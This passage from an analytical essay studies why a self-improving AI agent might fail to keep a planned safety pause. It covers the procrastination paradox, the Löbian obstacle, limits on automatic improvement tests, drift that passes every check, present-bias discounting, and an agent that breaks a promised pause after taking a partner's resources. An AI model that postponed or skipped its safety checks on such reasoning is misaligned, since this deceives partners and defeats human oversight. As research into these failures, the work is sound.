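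Quinn thought that the man's preferences could be reasonable and that he should choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it. A critic can reply that the man doesn't have a reason to accept every increase. Settings 19 and 20 may feel the same when he compares them directly, but they differ if he can tell 20 from 0 and can't tell 19 from 0. And if he can measure pain and money on one scale, the average increase must add more pain than $10,000 makes up for.

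An agent that compares each successor only with its immediate predecessor can approve every step and still end up worse off. Suppose each step adds 0.5 to the agent's utility by improving its abilities but subtracts 0.9 by slightly changing its goals, and the agent's tests detect losses from changed goals only when they exceed 1. The agent sees a gain at every step, but after 100 steps it is 40 worse off. If it had compared itself with the original version, it would have detected the change in its goals after two steps, when the loss reached 1.8. A pause is therefore more useful if the agent tests itself against the version that planned the pause as well as its immediate predecessor.

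Transitive preferences don't prevent every disaster in a finite sequence of steps, because an agent's own steps can change what it believes. Meacham discusses a case from Reed Richter in which a man stands halfway between Damascus and Aleppo. Death has predicted which city he will go to and is waiting for him there. If he is in neither city by nightfall, jackals will give him a worse death. Each city is an hour away and he has five hours. Whenever he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so under causal decision theory he should turn round. He wanders in the desert for four hours, tired and thirsty, until he has to head for the nearer city. An agent that took its own leaning towards a pause as evidence against pausing could waver in the same way.

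### Putting off the pause forever

Self-modifying agents face another version of the problem, in which delaying need not bring any gain. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. The agent can press it now, or do nothing and face exactly the same situation at the next moment.

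For "press the button", read "begin the pause". The agent wants to pause at some point in its climb, any rung will do, and at each rung it can begin the pause or take another improvement step. It reasons:

1. Suppose I don't begin the pause now.
2. My successor will either begin the pause or put it off.
3. It will put the pause off only if it has proved that the pause will still happen.
4. Whatever my successor proves is true.
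5. So the pause will happen either way.
6. So I needn't begin it now.

Each successor faces the same choice and reasons the same way, so the pause never begins. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

Every agent in the series wants the pause to happen. The agent isn't impatient and its goals don't change, unlike a naive agent that wrongly expects its later selves to share its preferences. But each agent relies on its successor's proof, which relies on the next successor's proof, and none of them ever starts the pause that would make the proofs true. The reasoning is harmless if there is a last rung at which the pause can begin, because an agent there can't put it off and the agents before it have good grounds for expecting it. The original ladder has such a rung, since the agent can pause only at rung 2.

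The paradox can arise even though no agent lasts forever. An agent that doesn't know when its self-improvement will end could follow this reasoning at every step until some failure ended the process.

The agent also can't stop trusting its successors. The discussion post *a simple model of the loebstacle* points out that an agent can rule out bad decisions by predicting each of its successor's choices only if the successor is in some sense less intelligent. An agent that improves itself therefore needs a general reason to expect its successor to make good decisions.

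### Löb's theorem and the trust between equals

A proof system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, and it is sound if everything it proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that has a default action and takes a different one only if it finds a proof that the alternative is at least as good. Anyone who believes the proof system is sound can conclude that this agent never does worse than the default.

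The agent wants to use the same argument to approve a successor of the same design. The successor will take either its default action or one it has proved to be at least as good, so it too will do no worse than its default. To complete the argument, the agent must prove that whatever its successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, the agent must prove within that system that everything the system proves is true.

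Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" only if it can already prove S. His proof uses a self-referential sentence, L, which states that if the system proves L, then S is true.

1. If the system proves L, it can also prove that it has done so. Putting these together gives a proof of S.
2. The system can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves that if L is provable, S is provable.
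3. By assumption, the system proves that if S is provable, S is true. It therefore proves that if L is provable, S is true.
4. This is what L says, so the system has proved L. By step 1, it proves S.

If S is "0 = 1", a system that proved that whatever it proves is true would also prove S, and so would be inconsistent. For the agent and its successor, the relevant statements have the form "this action is at least as good as the default". If the system proved that any such statement it can prove is true, it would prove that every action is at least as good as the default, including disastrous ones.

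An agent that instead uses a standard system such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, avoids the inconsistency but can't complete the argument. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. It prevents the agent from justifying even obviously safe changes, and it also affects an agent that doesn't change, because its future self is a successor that uses the same system. *Vingean Reflection*, a workshop summary of open problems, notes that an agent with a strict safety requirement may want to destroy itself because it can't prove that it will stay safe.

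The obstacle can also keep the agent from putting off its pause forever. The procrastination paradox depends on the agent's claim that whatever its successor proves is true, and an agent that uses ZFC can't establish this for a successor that also uses ZFC. It therefore finds no proof that putting off the pause is as good as beginning it, so it takes its default action, which may be to begin the pause. Fallenstein and Soares describe the obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox.

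This works only because the agent pauses by default. If its default were to take another improvement step, it would keep improving itself whenever it failed to find a proof. An agent that wants to keep to its planned pause should therefore make pausing the default and require a proof before continuing.

The same difficulties affect the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better. Such a machine can't verify another that uses the same proof system. Fallenstein and Soares explain that it also has trouble proving that a change is strictly better than no change. The machine can't rule out that its present system is inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves everything, so the unchanged machine might by luck approve the best possible policy, which no change could improve on.

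### Partial solutions

One solution is to give each successor a weaker proof system. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is down to T₀ and can't justify another in this way. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory, since a self-improving agent shouldn't have to reason from weaker assumptions as it becomes more capable. But the limit helps with a planned pause. An agent that began with T₇ could put the pause off at most seven times, because at T₀ it would have to take its default action, which is to pause.

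Another solution uses a rising series of systems. Fallenstein showed in 2013 that there is an infinite series of sound systems, each of which justifies trust in the next, as long as the agent relies only on proofs of a restricted class of statements. The class consists of statements that something holds at every time, where a computer can check whether it holds up to any given time. An example is "for every time t, the agent does not destroy the world up to time t". An agent using these systems can justify rewriting itself indefinitely.

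No finite check can refute "the pause will begin at some time", because the pause might always begin later, so the rising series doesn't give the agent the trust on which the procrastination paradox depends. A finite check could refute "the pause will begin by rung 2" if it were false, and the same is true of "no successor ever climbs without a test". An agent can therefore certify through an unlimited series of successors that they will keep a pause with a deadline or obey a standing rule, but not that they will eventually pause with no deadline.

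Discounting extends this method to decisions about expected utility. If each period's utility lies between 0 and 1 and the agent discounts by a factor of 0.9 per period, its total can't exceed 10, and everything after the first 50 periods adds at most about 0.05. The agent can therefore compare two actions by checking longer and longer stretches of time and allowing for the most that the remainder could add. Fallenstein and Soares show that if the numbers are computable fractions, the comparison becomes a statement that the rising series can handle.

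Discounting also gives the agent a reason not to delay. If a pause is worth 10 now, it is worth 9 one period later and 8.1 after that, and its value keeps falling toward 0, which is what the agent would get by never pausing. Starting dates are no longer equally good, so the agent will put the pause off only if the next improvement makes up for the loss.

Other designs avoid both the obstacle and the paradox, but *Vingean Reflection* lists several remaining flaws. Some require the agent to alter itself at every step, even when it has no other reason to. In another, the agent trusts an exact copy of itself about future decisions but not about the present one. In most of them, the agent can't trust its own notes. If it proves an important result, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later, it can conclude that it once proved the result, but not that the result is true. A successor could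 have the same problem when it reads its predecessor's record of a safety test or reasons for planning a pause.

An agent may not need proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch results on self-trust for some of these agents. But Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system designed to avoid the obstacle is still subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact verification with a requirement that an agent trust its successor approximately and over a limited period.

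### No perfect test for improvements

Even if an agent could trust its own proofs, it couldn't have a perfect test for improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no computable test approves all genuine improvements and nothing else.

In the simplest version of their proof, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The current agent scores 0. Its proposed successor contains a copy of the test and runs it on itself, then outputs 0 if the test approves and 1 if the test rejects. The test therefore either approves a successor that isn't an improvement or rejects one that is. Revising the test to handle this successor doesn't help, because another can be built around the revised test in the same way. The result holds for any measure of quality that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs score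 higher than others.

Relaxing the requirement slightly doesn't help either. Moser and colleagues show that no procedure can find an improvement in every list of proposals that contains one. A randomized test also can't keep its probability of error below one third in every case. Keeping the test secret may stop an outside party from designing a proposal to defeat it, but an agent that tests its own proposals can hardly keep the test secret from itself. The theorem leaves room for human judgement because it covers only fully automatic tests.

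An agent can avoid approving any bad step by rejecting everything, or avoid missing any good step by approving everything, but no program can guarantee both. If the agent requires a proof of improvement before each step, it will approve only good steps, provided its proof system is sound. But Moser and colleagues show that it will also miss infinitely many others that are equally good. A program can list every improvement that a given system can prove, but none can list all the genuine improvements and nothing else.

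What this does to the value of a pause depends on how many good steps the agent misses. Suppose the test at rung 2 of the ladder never approves an unsafe step but approves only a fraction c of the safe ones. Pausing to test and climbing only with approval is worth

170 + 11.875c

With a perfect test, pausing is worth 181.875. If the test approves only 60% of safe steps (c = 60%), pausing is worth about 177.1, less than the 178.1 the agent would get by climbing untested. Pausing is the best choice only if c is above about 68%. An imperfect test can therefore give an agent a good reason to skip its pause, but the agent needs an estimate of c to know whether it does. The theorem doesn't supply one, since it implies only that every test misses some good steps, not how often this test does.

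Once the agent has run the test, it shouldn't override the result on these grounds. If the test approves 60% of safe steps, a step without approval has an 11.6% chance of being unsafe, and climbing from rung 2 is worthwhile only if that chance is below 6.7%. In this case the agent would do best to stay on rung 2 even if it had never made certification a rule.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, finds a similar trade-off for tests that classify changes by their visible features, when safe and unsafe changes can look alike. To have a chance of never accepting an unsafe change, an agent must make the test stricter over time, so that the probabilities of error add up to a finite number. If they fall in proportion to 1/n², for example, the expected number of safe changes that the test accepts is also finite, and self-improvement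 eventually stops. Under some schedules in which they fall more slowly, self-improvement can continue, but progress is still slow. In one calculation with a million proposed changes and error probabilities that add up to 1, such a test accepts at most about 87 improvements.

A verifier that accepts only changes it can prove safe avoids this limit, and in the same calculation it accepts about 500,000 changes. Scrivens tried one on GPT-2, a small language model, and it accepted 35% of safe changes. The guarantee that it accepted no unsafe ones depended on estimates of how strongly the model reacts to changes. If the ladder's test approved only 35% of safe steps, pausing for it would be worth slightly less than stopping permanently.

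Moser and colleagues also show that an agent can have a perfect test if it considers a limited number of proposals and judges each only by what it does within a fixed time, because it can then run them all. The self-referring successor causes no trouble here, since it has to run the whole test inside itself and exceeds the time limit. But the test guarantees only performance within that limit, which can diverge over many steps from what the agent cares about.

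In their example, an agent can do ten tasks, but too slowly to get credit for any of them on the test. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another.

| Updates accepted | Successes within the time limit | Tasks it can really do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every update passes the test, and by the end the agent has lost half its abilities. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the general point that certifying each stage never certifies that safety will last.

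A longer test would have revealed the loss because it would have counted the slow successes. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a short time limit for most updates and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one, though they leave open how fast the agent could still drift if its proposals adapted to that schedule. Each longer evaluation is in effect a planned pause. An agent that decided whether to pause by looking at its recent scores would see five improvements in a row and no reason to stop.

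## How do preferences that shift over time undo a planned pause?

An agent with present bias may refuse its planned pause when the time comes, even if it has a reliable test, trusts its successors and learns nothing new as it improves. The loss from pausing is immediate and the benefit comes later, so the agent can approve of the pause when planning it but reject it once it is due.

### Why only one kind of discounting is safe

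Strotz distinguished two ways the date of a benefit can affect how much weight someone gives it. Someone may care more about champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason is just as strong in June as in August. Or they may care more about it as the day gets closer, so its weight keeps changing, and only this second kind of weighting can upset a plan.

In Strotz's harmony case, where the agent discounts at a constant rate, this can't happen. To see why, let λ(s) be the weight of a benefit that is s periods away. A trade-off between one period and the next depends on the ratio λ(s + 1)/λ(s), and s falls as both periods draw nearer. The agent is sure never to change its mind only if the ratio is always the same number, k. The weights are then

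λ(s) = kˢ

which is exponential discounting.

People don't generally discount like this. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, write that researchers no longer ask whether the exponential model is accurate, but which other model best explains the departures from it. One candidate is hyperbolic discounting, where

λ(s) = 1/(1 + κs)

and a larger κ means more impatience. Another is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968. Its weights are

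1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

The factor δ applies ordinary exponential discounting. A present-bias factor β below one reduces the weight of everything in the future.

To apply this to the ladder, assume that the agent loses 5 in the period when it pauses and saves an expected 8.75 one period later, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. One period before the pause, both amounts lie in the future, so the agent halves both and values the pause at 0.5 × (8.75 − 5) = 1.875. When the time to pause comes, the agent halves only the benefit, so it values the pause at 0.5 × 8.75 − 5 = −0.625 and refuses it.

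| Discounting | Weights for delays of 0, 1 and 2 | Pause valued one period ahead | Pause valued on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 2.588 | 2.875 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.333 | 0.417 | −0.625 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.875 | −0.625 |

With δ at 1, the agent keeps the pause if β is above 5/8.75, or about 0.57. Its choice also depends on when the loss occurs. If the agent bore the loss only when it collected its payoff, it would still halve both amounts when the time came to pause, and it would pause.

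### Too late and too soon

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) ask the reader to choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They think virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked in February, but most would put the work off when 1 April came. In their model, a person must do a task exactly once and can decide in each period only whether to do it now. Present bias makes people do the task too late if the cost is immediate and too soon if the reward is immediate.

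Even a slight bias can do a lot of damage when the agent can postpone its pause. Suppose the agent at rung 2 has a β of 0.9 and must run its test in one of eight periods, numbered 0 to 7, and each period of delay makes the test worth 0.5 less. In period 0, pausing at once is worth 0.9 × 8.75 − 5, or 2.875, and pausing in period 1 is worth 0.9 × (8.25 − 5), or 2.925. A naive agent therefore waits, intending to pause in period 1. When period 1 arrives, waiting is again better by 0.05, and the agent keeps delaying until the deadline. By then the pause yields only 0.25, compared with 3.75 at the start. If nobody enforced the deadline, the agent would skip the pause, because 0.9 × 5.25 is less than 5.

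A sophisticated agent works backwards from the deadline. It knows that in period 6 it would wait for period 7. In period 5, it therefore compares pausing at once, worth 0.625, with waiting two periods, worth 0.225, and would pause. By the same reasoning, it would also pause in periods 3 and 1, but not in 4, 2 or 0. It therefore waits once and pauses in period 1, for a gain of 3.25. This fits O'Donoghue and Rabin's general finding that when costs are immediate, a small present bias can severely harm naive people but not sophisticated ones.

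Foresight is less helpful once the pause has begun, because ending it may bring an immediate reward. Suppose the agent can end its pause in any of four periods, and longer testing makes the reward larger, at 8, 12, 18 or 27. Its β is now 0.5. A naive agent waits through the first two periods because it wrongly expects to hold out for the 27, which is worth 13.5 to it. In the third period it takes the 18. A sophisticated agent knows that it would take the 18 in the third period. In the second period, that future 18 would be worth only 9, so it would take the 12 instead. In the first period, the future 12 is worth only 6, so it takes the 8 and ends the pause immediately, two periods earlier than the naive agent.

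In both examples the sophisticated agent acts sooner. Quah and Strulovici prove a similar result for optimal stopping, where a naive agent always stops later than a sophisticated one with the same discount function. Whether acting sooner is good for a planned pause depends on whether the agent is choosing when to begin the pause or when to end it.

The effect of present bias also depends on how the investment pays. *Investment under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Grenadier and Wang, 2005) studies an entrepreneur who can make one irreversible investment and gains by waiting to see how its value develops. If the investment pays a lump sum, an entrepreneur with present bias invests earlier than a consistent one. A sophisticated entrepreneur invests earliest, because she expects her later selves to misuse the option to wait and so values it less. If the investment pays an income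 over many years, both naive and sophisticated entrepreneurs invest later than a consistent one, because the outlay is immediate and most of the income goes to later selves, whose receipts they discount heavily.

Because an improvement step is an irreversible investment, present bias should shorten the wait before a step whose benefits arrive all at once, but it may lengthen the wait before one whose benefits arrive gradually.

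### The smoker who always plans to quit

A pure case of procrastination comes from Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015), in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*. A smoker with a known lifetime can quit at any moment. The unpleasantness of quitting grows exponentially with time, in proportion to eˢᐟ², where s is the time from now. If he never quits, he avoids this but dies painfully, which is as bad as quitting would have been at the last moment. He discounts hyperbolically with κ = 1, so quitting after a delay of s feels to him like

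eˢᐟ²/(1 + s)

times the cost of quitting now. This is smallest when s is 1, where it is about 0.82. He plans to quit one unit of time from now. When that time comes, he has the same discount function and makes the same calculation, so quitting is again one unit away, and he smokes until he dies.

With ten units of life left, never quitting is e⁵/11, or about 13.5, times as bad for the smoker as quitting now, even after discounting. He would never choose this outcome. He reaches it because at every moment he compares quitting now with quitting soon, even though he won't quit soon.

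Huang and Nguyen-Huu propose that the smoker instead ask whether to stop now, given what his later selves will actually do. If they will never quit, he should quit at once unless he has less than about 2.51 units of time left, in which case the painful death is far enough off, after discounting, to be preferable. This rule is an equilibrium, meaning that no later self wants to depart from it as long as the others follow it. A sophisticated smoker would follow it. Under exponential discounting, the naive rule is already an equilibrium, so asking this question makes no difference.

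An equilibrium need not be unique or good. In the same model, always stopping immediately is an equilibrium, because someone who expects to stop a moment later gains nothing by continuing until then. Huang and Nguyen-Huu also consider managers deciding when to sell a company whose value fluctuates. For one set of numbers, any selling threshold between 0 and about 0.946 is an equilibrium. Naive managers plan to start with a threshold of 1 and raise it as they wait, but they restart the plan at each moment, so they sell as soon as the value reaches 1. If they then reason about their own behaviour, they move from that threshold to one of about 0.922. Two agents that know themselves perfectly could therefore keep different pauses because they started with different habits.

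### How many rounds of self-knowledge?

Hu and Zhou use this kind of reasoning to measure how time-inconsistent an agent is. A naive agent observes what it actually does, assumes it will do the same from now on, and chooses its present action again. It repeats this until its choices stop changing, at which point it behaves like a sophisticated agent. The more rounds this takes, the more time-inconsistent the agent is by their measure. With T periods to go, it takes at most T − 1 rounds.

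For the agent with the eight-period deadline and a β of 0.9, it takes six.

| Rounds completed | Period in which the agent pauses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |

After watching itself wait until period 7, the agent sees that it loses a lot by delaying and pauses at once. But an agent that expects to pause promptly also expects to lose little by waiting one more period, so in the next round it starts to procrastinate again. An agent that has just discovered its own weakness may keep its pause for a while and then relapse because it has come to trust itself.

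The number of rounds is a questionable measure of inconsistency, though, because it captures how far naive conduct is from sophisticated conduct, not how far either agent strays from its original plan. If β falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in this example, the bias is much worse, but the number of rounds drops from six to zero. The sophisticated agent now waits until period 7, as the naive one does, because it prefers even a seven-period delay to a loss of 5 today.

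### A gambler who can't leave

Distorted probabilities can also make preferences shift, as with the gambler who did the opposite of what she had planned. Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou (2019) explain in *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* that the probability of an event changes as earlier uncertainties are settled, and the distortion changes with it.

Consider a gambler who treats a probability p as if it were

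w(p) = √p/(√p + √(1 − p))²

which is the formula that Hu and Zhou use, at one of their settings. It makes small probabilities larger, so 1% counts as 8.3%, and moderate ones smaller, so 50% counts as 35.4%. She is about to toss a coin for 100. If she loses, she can leave with a consolation prize of 3 or exchange it for a 1% chance of 50. Like the risk-averse agent with the two lotteries, she counts each increase over the worst payoff at its distorted probability.

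Before the toss, a plan to leave if she loses is worth 3 + 97 × 0.354, or about 37.3, and a plan to take the long shot is worth about 35.4, so she plans to leave. After she loses, the long shot is worth 50 × 0.083, or about 4.2, which is more than the 3 she would get by leaving, so she stays. Her preference changes because the long shot raised her chance of winning at least 50 only from 50% to 50.5% before the toss, which she hardly noticed, but raises it from zero to 1% after she loses, and she exaggerates that 1% eightfold.

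According to Huang and colleagues, Sebastian Ebert and Philipp Strack showed that, under certain assumptions, a naive gambler never stops, because she always prefers some small bet with a slight chance of a large gain to leaving the table. Under related assumptions, a sophisticated gambler would like to play until she reached either an upper or a lower limit. But she knows that as she neared the upper limit, the small remaining chance of a large loss would frighten her into stopping early, so she never starts.

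Ebert and Strack regard both predictions as extreme, and Huang and colleagues find more moderate behaviour when the distortion takes other forms. Still, the mechanism could plausibly undo a planned pause. An agent that exaggerated small chances of a breakthrough could find a reason at every rung to take one more step, even where it had sincerely planned to pause.

Hu and Zhou report that stronger distortion makes behaviour more inconsistent. In their five-period example, a gambler with strong distortion needed two rounds of reasoning to become sophisticated, while a gambler with mild distortion needed one. But they also changed the curvature of the gambler's utility between the two cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distortion.

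### When the worst case changes

An agent with imprecise beliefs may judge each plan by the forecast under which the plan does worst, but that forecast can change over time.

*Timing decisions under model uncertainty* (Auster and Kellner, 2023) studies an agent that gains by acting later but may lose its chance if it waits too long, such as a start-up that wants to improve its product before a competitor reaches the market. A self-improving agent faces a similar choice when it decides how long to test before taking its next step. Suppose the step is worth 10 without testing, 13 after one period of testing and 20 after two, but nothing if a rival gets there first. Under one forecast, the rival has no chance of arriving in the first period and a 40% chance in the second. Under the other, it has a 20% chance in the first and none in the second.

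| Plan at the start | Value under first forecast | Value under second forecast | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Test for one period | 13 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Test for two periods | 12 | 16 | 12 |

The agent plans to test for two periods. After one period, no rival has appeared. Taking the step now is worth 13 for certain, while continuing to test is worth 0.6 × 20, or 12, under the first forecast. The agent therefore cuts its pause short, even though it had allowed for this situation when it made the plan. Auster and Kellner prove that when the forecasts disagree only about how much time is left, the agent acts as soon as acting is the better choice under any one of them, which may be earlier than it planned.

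If the forecasts also disagree about the payoff from acting, the agent often waits longer than it intended. It judges a short delay by whichever forecast gives the lowest payoff for acting now, whether the risk from waiting in that forecast is high or low. Even a tiny disagreement about payoffs can make a naive agent act too late instead of too soon. A forward-looking agent foresees the excessive delay and acts early to prevent it.

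Longer pauses also appear in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022). An agent pays to search for proof of something, such as that a new drug works, and must eventually give up if none appears. Early on, its worst case is that there is nothing to find, so it plans to stop after a reasonable time. When that time comes, it worries more about abandoning a drug that works, so it keeps searching. An agent looking for proof that its next step is safe could prolong a pause in the same way. A sophisticated agent knows that it would otherwise search too long, and may protect itself by stopping at random well before a reasonable time is up.

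Many economists avoid these reversals by assuming that the set of forecasts is rich enough to contain a single worst case that guides every choice. This works, but it restricts what the agent can be unsure about. Both papers drop the assumption to examine how an agent behaves without it.

### Plans that work only because others expect them

The agents in all these cases weigh time or risk in an unusual way. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a planner with ordinary preferences can face the same problem if other people act on what they expect it to do. For example, a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not protect houses there. If people believed this, nobody would build. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer to build dams, so they build.

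A pause can have the same structure. In a version of the ladder where pausing at rung 2 loses 10 instead of 5, the test is still worth 8.75, so the pause by itself leaves the agent 1.25 worse off. But at rung 0, a partner who would feel safer if the agent paused offers it resources worth 4, provided the partner expects the pause to happen. The agent has a 0.9025 probability of reaching rung 2, so the plan with the pause is better than the plan without it by 4 − 0.9025 × 1.25, or about 2.9.

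By the time the agent reaches rung 2, it already has the resources. Pausing can only leave it 1.25 worse off, so it climbs. A partner who foresees this offers nothing, and the agent loses the 2.9. No amount of patience would help, because the benefit came from the partner expecting a pause, and it arrived before the pause did. The next section discusses resolve, including whether having planned to pause gives the agent a reason to do so anyway.

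### Would an artificial agent have such preferences?

The designers of an artificial agent can choose how it discounts, and they have more safe options than Strotz's result suggests. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let an agent use a different set of weights at every age. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. They prove that the agent keeps its plans in every possible environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

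d(k, t) = αₖ × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which plan is best, which proves one direction. For the other direction, if the ratio between the weights of two dates ever changed, one could offer the agent a choice between a smaller reward at one date and a larger reward at the other. The rewards could be sized so that the change in the ratio reversed the agent's preference.

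If the weights depend only on delay, only exponential discounting satisfies this condition. But an agent can also satisfy it by fixing a weight for each date and never revising it. For example, it might care equally about everything up to a fixed retirement date and about nothing afterwards. Or it might give date t a weight of 1/t². At date 1, it then values the next period a quarter as much as the present one, and at date 10 about 83% as much. It becomes more patient with age but never changes a plan. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), which tests different discount functions in a working planning program, describes a consistent function whose horizon lengthens in this way as an effective choice.

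Some natural designs fail the test, such as a program that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead, so that its horizon moves forward with it. Lattimore and Hutter describe such an agent, which cares only about the present step and the next one. It can collect 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, and the reward keeps growing the longer it waits. At each step it plans to collect at the next one, so it never receives anything. On the ladder without risk, an agent that looked only one rung ahead would do the same. With exponential discounting, it would eventually collect.

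It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Lattimore and Hutter note that programs for games such as chess commonly search to a fixed depth, and that serious inconsistency seems rare among them, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way. They also prove that an agent's loss, measured from the start, is at most roughly the sum of the changes in its weights from one step to the next. An agent whose weights are nearly consistent therefore loses little, and rounding errors are harmless. But small changes add up, and they construct a case in which the loss comes close to this limit, so an agent whose discounting shifted slightly with each of many improvement steps would have no assurance that its loss would be small.

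An agent could also acquire present bias without anyone choosing it. If people depart from exponential discounting as robustly as Ericson and Laibson report, a system that learns by imitating human decisions might learn to discount as people do. This is a conjecture about training that the theory of discounting doesn't settle.

A more surprising challenge comes from Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*. They argue that a truly forward-looking agent must care about its overall well-being in every future period, and that such an agent is bound to be time-inconsistent. One can see why from a simple case. Let u be the agent's momentary utility and U its overall well-being, with

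Uₜ = uₜ + γUₜ₊₁ + γ²Uₜ₊₂ + …

These weights produce quasi-hyperbolic discounting, although they look exponential, because utility two periods from now counts twice, once directly through Uₜ₊₂ and once through Uₜ₊₁, which already includes it. With γ at 0.45, the resulting weights on momentary utility are 1, 0.45, 0.405, 0.3645 and so on, which correspond to a β of 0.5 and a δ of 0.9. The agent would value the pause at about 1.29 one period ahead and −1.06 on arrival.

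One may object that the agent is double-counting, since its overall well-being in the next period already includes everything later. If it cared only about that and its present utility, it would discount exponentially. Galperti and Strulovici would reply that such an agent looks only one period ahead. Either way, a designer can't assume that an agent is consistent just because it is rational and cares about its future.

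### The reply from consistency

The sophisticated agent anticipates its actions correctly and still can't carry out the plan it likes best, so a defender of self-improving agents can't dismiss time inconsistency as a human failing. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls time inconsistency an artifact of bad planning, in which the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. That description fits the smoker but not the sophisticated agent.

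The reply is sound if limited to the claim that an agent with consistent discounting will never refuse a pause because of its discounting. Lattimore and Hutter prove that for such an agent, the best plan made at the start has the same value as the choices of either a naive or a sophisticated agent. But consistent discounting doesn't protect an agent from distorted probabilities, a changing worst case or a partner who acts on expectations, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent's successors will discount the same way. An agent that found a present bias in itself might try to remove it, one of the commitments considered later.

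The reply also suggests a way to find out why an agent is refusing. Suppose the agent at rung 2 declines to pause, and someone offers it the same pause in the next period, on the same terms. An agent that has learned that the next step's risk is only 2% will decline this too, because the test would now lose more value than it adds. An agent with a β of 0.5 will accept, since a pause one period away is still worth 1.875 to it. If it declines again when that period arrives, new information is unlikely to be the reason.

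## Is it rational to keep a plan one would not choose now?

At rung 2, an agent would rather skip its planned pause if it has present bias, or if its partner has already handed over the resources promised in return for the pause. Judged from rung 0, the agent loses by skipping in both cases. An outside device could hold it to the plan, but it might not need one if having made the plan were itself a reason to carry it out.

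Meacham distinguishes two senses of binding oneself. An agent may have an extra option, as Ulysses did when he could have himself tied to the mast, or it may have the willpower to do whatever it plans. Willpower can't help an agent that follows standard decision theory, because carrying out a plan with lower expected utility than its alternatives would violate that theory. Keeping the pause through willpower alone can therefore be rational only under a different account of rational choice.

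### The case for choosing afresh

Peter Hammond gave the classic argument for choosing afresh in 1988. He considered an agent working through a decision tree, which sets out every choice and chance event the agent may face. He required that the agent's behaviour depend only on the consequences available to it, and that it later carry out the plan it endorsed at the start. He also required separability, which means that at any point the agent does what it would do if the part of the tree still ahead were the whole problem.

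Under separability, the agent at rung 2 should choose as a newcomer would if they took over the climb with the same beliefs and preferences but had no part in the plan. On the original ladder, the newcomer would pause. If both have a present-bias factor of 0.5, the newcomer would skip the pause, so the agent should skip it too. The agent with the partner should also skip it, because a newcomer who already had the resources would gain nothing by pausing and lose 1.25.

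Hammond showed that, given a further technical assumption, an agent that meets these conditions maximises expected utility. Agents with other preferences must break one of the conditions, and choosing afresh can then make them worse off. For example, before the coin toss, the gambler who distorts probabilities values a plan to leave after a loss at 37.3, but she knows she would stay, which she values at only 35.4.

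Edward McClennen's answer was to give up separability. A gambler who leaves because she planned to leave gets the 37.3. A gambler with the same preferences loses if she also has a habit of choosing afresh, so her loss doesn't discredit the preferences by themselves.

A defender of separability can reply that nothing the agent does at rung 2 will change what happened before it. Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, raises this worry by asking whether the acting self's perspective shouldn't settle what is rational. He answers that someone who forms an intention expects the story they are living through to carry their later self along. An agent about to rebuild itself has less reason to expect that.

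### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning, and you are then free not to drink. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

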